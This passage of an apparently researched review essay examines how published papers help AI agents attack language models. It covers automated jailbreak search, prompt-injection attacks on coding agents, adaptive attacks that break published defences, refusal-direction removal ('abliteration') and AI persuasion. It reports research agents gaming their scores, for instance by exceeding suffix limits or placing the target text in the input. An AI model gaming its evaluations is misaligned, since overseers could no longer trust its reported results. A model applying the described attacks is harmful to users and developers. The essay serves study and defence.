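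Part of the gap arose because the agents with the library started from stronger attacks. On new targets, GCG's loss on Qwen was 7.6, compared with about 4.0 for the strongest older methods. GPT-5.5 also used more tokens with the library (260 million) than without it (154 million). Panfilov and colleagues appear to have run each combination once, so chance may also have contributed.

A lower loss on random tokens doesn't necessarily mean a more successful attack. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the agents with the lowest losses did have the highest success rates, but nobody tested that model with the methods from the runs without the library. The experiment also removed 32 methods at once, so it can't show what withholding one paper would achieve.

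### Recombination, gaming and access

The agents made progress mainly by combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. One method, ADC, did worse than GCG on Qwen, with a loss of 8.6 on new targets. Claude combined it with a technique from another paper, and a tuned version of the combination had a loss of 0.27. Kimi independently arrived at the same combination. A method that looks too weak to be dangerous can therefore be a valuable part of a stronger attack, which would be hard for an editor or reviewer to foresee.

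New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape a dead end, where no small change to the suffix improves it. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamental novelty, but they regard the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, because their loop made the agent complete a full attack run for every idea. A human researcher would examine intermediate results and try out half-formed ideas. That explanation is plausible but untested. The lack of novelty should not reassure defenders much, since recombining existing ideas was enough to beat every published method in these tests. It does suggest that agents of this kind depend on people to keep publishing ideas.

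The agents also gamed the score. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points and began new runs from the previous run's best suffix. These tricks made the loss on the practice request tiny but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 discovered within eight attempts that it could satisfy the random-token task by putting the wanted text into the input, without improving the algorithm. Panfilov and colleagues told it to stop and left that version out of their main comparison.

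Somebody therefore has to supervise the loop, or at least test what it produces on fresh cases. But the rules matter less to an attacker than to a researcher. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request has no reason to respect a limit on the suffix's length, and can sensibly save time by starting from an earlier suffix.

The need for white-box access is a more serious restriction, because it rules out attacks on models that run on a company's servers, except with suffixes that transfer from another model. Panfilov and colleagues did not test that kind of transfer. Their attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B also fed tokens directly into the model. If someone typed the same suffix into a chat window, the software might split it into different tokens and the attack could fail.

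Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the potential for high-risk misuse is limited, because their attacks need this access and are not much stronger than earlier ones. That seems right for closed models. An open-weight filter is more exposed, because an attacker can download a copy and prepare suffixes against it in private. The attacker would still have to guess the safety policy a particular company has given it.

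Unreadable suffixes are also easy to detect. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) notes that filters can flag text that is too improbable to be normal language. Most of the suffixes that worked on the safeguard model were unreadable in this way. Many of those that worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B contained fragments of readable instructions, so these filters might catch fewer of them.

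### Attacks that need only the model's answers

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for black-box attacks that draws directly on new papers. An agent searches an academic database for recent jailbreak papers and scores each on the novelty of its method, its difference from attacks already in the system's library and its reported success. It then implements the promising attacks and tests them on a small set of harmful requests, revising any that succeed on fewer than 30%. The agent may also combine principles from several papers into attacks that none of them contains.

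Zhou and colleagues started with four attacks that people had devised, and the agent added eight. They then compared three versions of the library on Llama-3.1-70B:

| Attacks in the library | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The four human attacks | 75% |
| The eight added by the agent | 78% |
| All twelve | 82% |

The eight additions raised the success rate by 7 points. With 240 test requests, a difference that size is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. (One passage in the paper gives 86% for the full library, but both of its tables give 82%.) The experiment also had no condition without published attacks, since the four human attacks came from the literature or from a known jailbreaker. It measured what newer methods add to a good starting set, which is a narrower question than the one in the Claudini test, and the effect was smaller.

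The benefit may be greater on a well-defended model. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full system succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 14% for the best single attack in its starting library and 5% or less for each of the four rival automated methods. But Zhou and colleagues did not test the smaller libraries on that model, so the gain may come from how the system selects and combines attacks. They also tested only models that are now old.

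In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave their agent, Claude Opus 4.6, more freedom by letting it rewrite any part of a program that generates jailbreaks. After each change, the program attacked its targets for five minutes while three other models judged the answers. Attack success made up 60% of the score, and variety and coverage made up the rest, to keep the agent from relying on one trick. The agent kept a change if it raised the score and undid it otherwise.

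Gautam and colleagues collected the 200 best prompts from a run and tested them on five models that were not used in it. The prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the strongest existing collection. One of the five models, GPT-4.1-mini, is closely related to a model used in development, and 88% of the prompts worked on it. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, which cuts the lead from 17 points to 8.5. Only 3% of the prompts worked on GPT-5.2, the most resistant of the five.

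The study also compared different degrees of freedom, on GPT-4.1. The averages below cover the later part of each run:

| What the agent could change | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings and written templates for prompts | 64% |
| The whole program | 79% |

The agent did better when it wrote the whole program than when it wrote only prompt templates. The gap was narrowest between the best single rounds, which reached 85% with the whole program and 83% with templates. The agent used its extra freedom to build prompts in code, merge several techniques and choose different techniques for different kinds of harm.

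A second run, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, is more relevant to stronger models. The known techniques in the starting program succeeded 1–2% of the time. The agent then added two others, one that hides requests in a cipher and one that puts many harmless examples before them. With these additions, its collected prompts succeeded about 12% of the time on GPT-5.4 and about 27% on o4-mini. They also succeeded 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, which the agent had not attacked. None of the existing collections succeeded more than about 1% of the time on either GPT model.

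Gautam and colleagues call these two techniques inventions, but other researchers had published attacks of both kinds in 2024, and the agent's training data could have included them. The agent's instructions also suggested encoding requests and using examples. The study shows that an agent can find and adapt the right method for a difficult target, but it is weak evidence that the agent could do so without the literature.

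The two runs together cost $116 in model fees, took about 15 hours and needed no graphics processors. That makes AutoRISE more accessible than Claudini to someone with few resources. However, its prompts are less dependable than the averages suggest. When Gautam and colleagues sent the same prompts again, only about 29% of the successes against GPT-5.4 and 43% of those against o4-mini recurred.

### Explanations as well as prompts

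An attack on an agent can do more damage than an attack on a chatbot, because the agent can change files and run commands. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used an autoresearch loop to find weaknesses in Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, with each agent running one of three Chinese models. Their system stores each attack with an explanation of why it works.

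Before each attempt, the attacking agent must write down a hypothesis and the evidence that would refute it. For example, it might propose that a target will accept a mere claim of ownership as permission for a sensitive action. The hypothesis is false if the target checks who owns the account. The system keeps a hypothesis as an explanation only after at least three confirmations and a sufficiently high confirmation rate. Every ten rounds, a separate critic looks for weak hypotheses and signs of gaming. This process produced 117 explanations, which fall into eight families. The largest family consists of false claims of authorisation, and the second largest consists of ways to split a harmful action into steps that look innocent.

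Mao and colleagues then froze these explanations and allowed one attack on each unseen case. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method, an adaptation of AutoRISE. Removing the requirement to state what would refute a hypothesis lowered success by 13 percentage points on average, so rigorous explanation seems to have helped.

The difference between 47.0% and 32.8% exaggerates the value of the method, because the attacking agent used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of its rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max during their search. Mao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen-3.7-Max throughout, though they left out AutoRISE. Their system tied with the best rival on one benchmark, led by about 11 points on another, and led by one point on a third.

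Mao and colleagues also replayed the attacks that the benchmarks' creators had published, without any search. Averaged in the same way, these attacks succeeded about 37.0% of the time, more often than any of the five rival search methods. On one of the three benchmarks, they slightly outperformed the new system. They had the advantage of being written for those benchmarks, but the result shows that an elaborate search can do worse than copying what is already public.

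Mao and colleagues also used explanations found on one model to attack another. These attacks succeeded on average 88% as often as attacks using explanations found on the second model itself. This matters for what a cautious author might leave out of a paper. A working prompt is a data hazard that can become ineffective when developers update their model. An explanation of why the prompt works is an idea hazard, because an agent may be able to use it to write new prompts for other models, but developers can also use it to work out what to repair.

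Mao and colleagues did not measure how the system performs without published attacks. In the experiments on instructions hidden in outside content, every method received examples from a public competition.

### Attacking without a library

Some models can jailbreak others without being given a collection of methods. Hagendorff and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They gave each model the same general instructions and a harmful goal from a set of 70. The model then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, planning its next message out of the target's sight. No human helped once a conversation had begun.

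The headline success rate of 97.14% counts a goal as a success if at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score, which happened for 68 of the 70 goals. Results varied widely by attacker and target. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of the goals, but Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its strategy. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to at least one attacker for 90% of the goals, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so for less than 3%.

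Reasoning made a clear difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, only 4 of 900 answers received the highest score. They argue that jailbreaking has become cheap and available to non-experts, and that more capable models may weaken the safety of other models.

But these attackers still relied on human knowledge. Their instructions set out persuasion strategies, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that the models mostly used those and showed little further creativity. The advice took up only a paragraph, and much of it is common knowledge about persuasion, so withholding technical papers would do little to stop this kind of attack.

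Technical methods seem to matter more when the target model is harder to attack. Conversation alone almost never worked on Claude 4 Sonnet, and AutoRISE's familiar techniques worked on the weaker targets but failed on GPT-5.4. No study has tested this directly by giving the same agent different amounts of the literature and having it attack both weak and strong models.

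## How papers on defences and model internals help attackers

Research meant to protect AI systems can also help attackers. A paper about a defence shows them what they have to get around, and a paper about a model's internals can show them where its safety behaviour lies. Most of the evidence about defence papers comes from experiments in which researchers broke each other's defences. Research on internals has also been used outside experiments. A 2024 study of why chat models refuse requests showed how to stop them refusing, and people have since used the idea to alter models that anyone can download.

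### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

The longest record of broken defences is for adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers publish hundreds of defences against these every year, and experts can typically break one in a few hours without new ideas.

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, tested whether GPT-4 could do the programming for such a break. He had broken many defences himself. His target was AI-Guardian, a defence accepted at a leading security conference that year. AI-Guardian applies a secret alteration to every image before classifying it, so an attack prepared without knowing the alteration should fail.

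GPT-4 wrote a working version of the defence from the paper's description alone, and Carlini tested attacks on it until AI-Guardian's designers sent him their code. He found that an attacker could recover the secret by sending the system images and studying its outputs. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code, and the attack cut the defence's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

Carlini supplied the ideas and GPT-4 wrote the code. He thought the defence was obviously insecure just from reading the paper, which reported that attacks mostly failed even when the attacker could turn the image into a completely different picture. That is impossible, so the original tests must have been faulty. Several of his early ideas also failed, although GPT-4 programmed them correctly, and he was sure that writing the code by hand would have been faster. GPT-4 therefore gave him little or no uplift, and a novice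 with GPT-4 would have lacked his ideas.

### Agents that attack defences on their own

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that requires an agent to both devise and carry out attacks on defences for image classifiers. It includes 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course. For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the code and 1,000 images. It must alter the images, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier mislabels them. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

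General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works through the attack in four steps. They published their first results in March 2025. The second version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published in July, includes results for newer models.

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Teaching exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
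| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March) | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March) | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 (July) | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents (July) | 37% | 87% |

The exercises are cleaned-up versions of defences from the literature, so much of the gap between the columns probably comes from the quality of the code. Old and badly documented code gave the real defences some accidental protection. The first step was just to run the defence in a standard form, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed this for 31 of the 51 real defences. None of the models in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. Carlini and colleagues themselves selected 211 papers with public code, but after a few hours of effort they could get the defences from only 46 of them to run.

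The attacks in the March version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, an attacker could afford to attack every defence in the collection even if few attacks succeeded. All the models in the table are now old, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models.

### Whether reading the paper helped

In two side experiments from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether published papers helped an AI agent break defences. Other researchers had already published successful attacks on some of the defences, but putting the attack paper into the agent's context did not significantly raise its success rate. In early trials, access to the paper on the defence itself didn't help either, and sometimes made the agent do worse.

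This is limited evidence that papers are harmless, because the agent always had the defence's code and the experiments measured only what a paper adds to it. Carlini and colleagues explain that the agent got stuck on the code before the description of the defence would have been useful. They also cite an earlier argument that people learn more from a defence's code than from a paper's imperfect account of it. With only 51 real defences, chance could easily hide a gain of several percentage points from the papers.

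The obstacle that stopped those agents has probably shrunk. Jailbreak Foundry's agents have since turned dozens of papers into working programs, and an agent that can get the code to run may be able to benefit from a paper's ideas. The agents in *Claudini* did much better with a library of published attacks than with only one, although the library consisted of working code. Nobody appears to have repeated the AutoAdvExBench comparison with a newer model, so papers may still add little to what agents get from code on this task.

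### Twelve broken defences for language models

Developers usually test a defence for language models on a fixed collection of known attacks. A harder test is an adaptive attack, designed against one particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

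They used four kinds of attack. One calculated prompts from the model's internals, and another trained a language model by trial and error to write better attacks. In a third, a language model repeatedly proposed variations on the most successful prompts so far. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. These are their results for 11 of the 12:

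| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Draws the model's attention to the user's task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Above 90% |
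| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Checks the agent's actions with a hidden second run | 95% |

The remaining defence, Data Sentinel, also failed, though Nasr and colleagues measured it differently. For most of the 12 defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Meta-SecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks. The rates are not comparable between defences, because Nasr and colleagues based each test on the defence's original evaluation.

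Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON provides a rare direct measurement of how much a defence paper helps an attacker. MELON protects an agent from prompt injection by running it a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from outside material rather than the user. Without any description of MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacking model had full knowledge of the paper and the code, it quickly found a way to exploit the difference between the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

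For an attacker that already had a capable model, the paper and code thus cut the share of failed attacks by 19 percentage points, from 24% to 5%. But the test covered only one defence on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and it didn't measure the paper's effect separately from the code's.

The 76% also matters because the search achieved most of its success without any information about MELON. The same seems to be true of several other defences. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the attacks that worked on models with a prompting defence and those that worked on the same models without one. An attacker who can try repeatedly and see the results may not need to know a defence's design. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. A paper would probably be more useful to an attacker who gets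 only a few attempts before a company closes the account.

People still did better than the automated methods. On a selected subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every case, often with limited information about the system. The comparison dates from 2025 and favours the humans, because it counts a success by any of them.

Researchers have since begun to test new defences against adaptive attacks, but these attacks vary greatly in strength. *CoDeL* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection that was trained together with an evolving attacker. In a test with attacks that adapt to each defence, it reports a success rate of 8.1% against the new defence and 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had broken Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time on the benchmark from which that test was derived. The setups may differ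 in other ways, but a defence that resists one adaptive attack may still fail against a stronger one.

### The argument that such defences were never secure

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that fails once somebody describes it was never secure, and that publication only reveals this. They follow a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. They acknowledge that people could misuse their attack methods, but consider silence more dangerous, because companies would go on deploying defences that only appear robust. *Claudini* makes a similar argument for publishing attack algorithms, that the weaknesses exist regardless and that silence helps only the attackers who would find them anyway.

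AI-Guardian supports this argument well. It relied on a secret that an outsider could extract with queries, so keeping the paper private would have protected the defence only until somebody tried to do so. MELON partly supports the argument, since most but not all of the attacks succeeded without the paper.

However, the principle works best in cryptography, where designers can publish the method, keep a short key secret and still have a system that nobody can practically break. Language models have no comparable defence yet, so companies have to choose among imperfect ones, which can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. A research agent that reads the paper and adapts the attack could help these attackers the most. Publishing an attack on a weak defence can therefore increase the number of people who can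 break it, even if the defence was never secure.

Whether that increase outweighs the benefit to defenders depends on how they use the information. Nasr and colleagues want developers to release simple versions of their defences with code, so that others can try to break the defences before anyone relies on them. This works if the developers can still change the product, but less well once people have downloaded the model.

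### The refusal direction

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern in these numbers that can be strong or weak. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled whether it refused requests. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

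The finding helps explain some other attacks. Arditi and colleagues found that one of the unreadable suffixes that attack algorithms such as GCG produce strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. They examined only one suffix on one model, so other suffixes may work differently.

They also showed that someone with a model's parameters could use the finding to disable refusals permanently. The change did little damage to the model's other abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families they tested, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 1.5 points. Scores on a fourth test, which measures truthfulness, fell slightly more.

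Arditi and colleagues described the attack themselves and discussed its ethics, so nobody had to discover a harmful use for their paper. They argued that it "marginally lowers the bar" for misusing open-weight models without substantially changing the risk. People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. The new method was simpler, needed no examples of harmful answers, and cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

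### The spread of models without refusals

Others soon turned the idea into guides and tools, and practitioners now call this way of removing refusals abliteration. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of the resulting models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 original models without refusals to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Others repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on an ordinary computer.

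These totals include models altered by fine-tuning and other methods, so they can't all be traced to Arditi and colleagues' paper. Models without refusals also existed more than a year before that paper appeared. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and the number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. The two studies searched in different ways and probably drew different lines between originals and copies, so comparing their totals doesn't show a trend.

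A sharper change came in November 2025, about 17 months after the paper, when a free tool reduced removing refusals to a single command. According to 10a Labs, the job had until then required a working knowledge of how language models are built. People uploaded about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the 4.5 months afterwards. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

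The tool accounted for about 54% of the new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period, people were also producing about 155 a month by other methods, well above the earlier total of 89. So the tool probably caused much of the increase but not all of it. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that ideas mainly help experts, while code helps the less skilled. A research agent could shorten the delay between idea and code by writing such a tool soon after the paper appears.

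It is harder to say how many people use these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular models each had more than 2.5 million downloads, so a typical model must have had far fewer than the average. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, warns that bots, automated tests and repeated downloads inflate such figures, particularly for small models. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to many users. The report nevertheless finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other available measures of use.

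10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use the models. Its AI classifier labelled a quarter of them explicitly malicious, but nobody checked the labels by hand. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the removal tool existed. The rise coincided with improvements to a service that makes models easy to install. Ease of use seems to have mattered more to developers than the supply of altered models.

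*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of these models. Removing a model from the site does little to stop its spread once copies exist. After 10a Labs collected its data, one account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate.

### How much harm the altered models enable

A model that has stopped refusing will answer more harmful requests, but it gains no new knowledge. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, who profiled 8,608 altered models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, though a model can comply and still give a poor answer.

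*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several tests that separate a model's willingness to comply from its ability. In one, removing refusals raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the model's score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, altered programming models complied with requests to insert security flaws into code, but their success rate depended on model size. The refusals in these models evidently held back little ability that an attacker could have used.

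That is reassuring only about weak models. Since the change leaves most of a model's abilities intact, an altered version of a stronger model will be more dangerous. The tests also appear to have scored models working alone, so they don't measure uplift, which would require comparing what people achieve with an altered model to what they achieve with an ordinary one.

### Models that resist the change

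Developers of open-weight models can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded, so they can only try to make the next release harder to alter. The developer of the removal tool has said that the original technique increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model. He applied several removal methods under the same conditions and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the altered models still refused.

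The newer models were not consistently harder to alter. With methods based on refusal directions, they kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. With a newer method that doesn't look for a direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Most comparisons of individual pairs were too noisy to be conclusive, and Young limited the search for each model, so a more patient attacker might do better. Because of the newer method, attackers no longer depend entirely on the 2024 finding, and defences designed only to hide the refusal direction may lose their value.

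Several groups have developed such defences. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, which disguises the signal that attackers look for. With AMRA, the refusal score after an attack was only 2.16 points higher on one model and 14.70 points higher on another, but AMRA also reduced the second model's usefulness more.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase, 2026) has the widest comparison, testing its own defence and six published ones against five attacks on eight models. The INSEP defence trains a model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, which leaves less of a difference for an attacker to find. The table shows results on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, for the four defences designed against this kind of alteration. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over the five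 attacks.

| Defence | Harm score after attack | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 99% |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 99% |
| ART | 0.35 | 98% |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 100% |

ReFAT made this model easier to attack than it was with no defence. AMRA had the lowest harm score, but partly because the model often produced gibberish, so measuring harm alone can make a broken model look safe. When Brugere and colleagues combined harm with several measures of usefulness, INSEP ranked first on average on all eight models, and each of the other defences did worse than no defence on at least two of them.

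No one has yet tested INSEP in the way Nasr and colleagues recommend. The attackers mostly used prompts similar to those in INSEP's training, and none redesigned their search for the defended model. Brugere and colleagues also left out fine-tuning, another way to remove refusals. They say that INSEP makes attacks harder but can't stop every attacker.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier defence, which plants a false signal in a model before its release so that automated tools for removing refusals delete this decoy instead. Young reports that the decoy cut one tool's success rate on a Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. But *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that an attacker who adapts to the decoy can bring the rate back up to 65%. A published description of the decoy gives attackers a reason to look for it.

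*Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals, so it proposes making the model's answers to dangerous requests false. Publication might do less damage to this defence than to most, because attackers who had read the paper would know not to trust the answers but would still have to find the true ones.

Research on resistant models also builds on the work that made the attacks possible. INSEP, AMRA and the decoy method all target the refusal direction, so their designers needed the 2024 finding as much as the attackers did. Publishing comparisons of these defences also helps attackers choose a model to alter, because the comparisons show which defences fail. Brugere and colleagues decided to publish anyway, reasoning that developers would otherwise keep relying on defences that don't work.

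## Disinformation, surveillance and evading detectors

Published research can also help people use AI to spread disinformation, keep watch on the public or pass off machine-written text as human. Most of the papers that could help have harmless aims, such as measuring bias or recognising objects in photographs. Researchers have tested several cases. In most of them, people studied the literature and designed the system, and the model only did the work they gave it.

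### Harmful plans from harmless papers

Hashemi and colleagues came closest to having models repurpose research themselves. They had three models turn 51 language-processing papers into harmful research proposals. The models complied only after being jailbroken. Each then worked through seven stages based on the scientific method, from a harmful research question to the plan's effects on society.

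GPT-4.1's plan for misusing a bias-measuring tool included a step to test whether a content filter would detect the manipulation. The model also compared four possible datasets and chose the paper's own tool as the most suitable. But its instructions were to consider the paper's materials first, so the choice is weak evidence that the tool is unusually useful for manipulation.

Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the only assessment is the models' own grading, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. These are the ranges of the average overall scores that each model gave to the three sets of proposals:

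| Model acting as judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 to 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 to 4.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.54 to 3.79 |

GPT-4.1 barely distinguished between proposals. Its scores for its own proposals had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, so they do little to separate dangerous plans from weak ones. In one case, Gemini's plan did not name the dataset it relied on. Gemini and Grok both identified the omission when they graded the plan, but GPT-4.1 recorded the dataset as present.

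The study shows that a jailbroken model can easily produce ideas for misuse, but not whether any of them would work or how much the papers contributed. The record for each paper consisted of its title, web address and topic, so it is unclear how much of the text the models read. In a pilot test, Hashemi and colleagues wrote a harmful question themselves, about using disinformation to win an election, and the models produced a proposal for that too. A model might therefore plan just as well without a paper, but the main experiment did not test models without papers.

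### Political persuasion

The evidence on whether chatbots can change people's minds is much better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

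The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways to make the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
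| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A reward model, used with open-weight models | 2.3 |
| A reward model, used with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

The reward model was a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

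Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. However, their reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service, so the whole system could not run on a laptop, although the small chatbot could. A propagandist would have to either use OpenAI's service too or build a reward model from an open-weight model, an approach the researchers did not test.

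The most persuasive chatbots made many claims in their replies, and many were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The experiments measured opinions about policy, so they don't show how easily a chatbot could make someone believe a particular lie.

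The simplest lesson an agent could take from this paper is to argue with facts, which takes one sentence to explain and needs no code. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and adding the advice to use facts raised that to 10.6. The paper could also save a propagandist effort, because it shows that personal data adds less than half a point and that some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, do worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

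The reward model would be harder to copy. An agent could write the training code, but it couldn't get tens of thousands of measurements of real people's opinions from the paper. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their code and replication materials, so someone copying the model would need to collect only the data missing from those materials. No one seems to have tested how much the paper would help an agent make a chatbot more persuasive.

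Human researchers have already reused the main finding. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told their chatbots to use the fact-based strategy that had worked best in the earlier study, then compared the chatbots with human persuaders. The chatbots moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary crowd workers did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

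Learning the technique did not help the debaters much. Of the 56, 43 came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their past conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The published technique is apparently more useful to people who have a model write their messages than to people who write their own.

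These conversations all took place in arranged studies. The 2025 paper notes that outside such studies, few people may want a long, fact-filled argument about politics with a chatbot. The 2026 experiments partly address another doubt, whether such conversations affect what people do. In text conversations, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The 2026 paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to talk with the public.

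### From computer vision to surveillance

The best evidence that people repurpose research for surveillance comes from before research agents existed. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues, studied papers from a leading conference on computer vision, the field that teaches machines to interpret images. According to Nature Asia's press release, the study covered more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

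In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. This included recognising faces and other body parts, detecting people as they shop or attend events, and analysing places such as homes and offices. The papers often used vague language that hid these uses, for example by calling people "objects".

These figures are easy to overinterpret. The conference grew greatly over the period, so the share of its papers about surveillance may have grown less than the number. A patent can cite a paper without depending on it, and many patents never become products. Software that extracts data about people can also serve harmless purposes, such as helping a car avoid pedestrians.

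A narrower definition gives a very different picture. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, used language models to identify the tasks described in about 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted a paper as surveillance research if it addressed one of six tasks:

- recognising faces
- recognising the same person in different images
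- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool face recognition

By this measure, only 5.5% of the papers concerned surveillance, and the share stayed fairly stable. Acharya and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they left out general techniques that are also useful for surveillance, such as removing noise from images, which can improve both wedding photographs and security footage.

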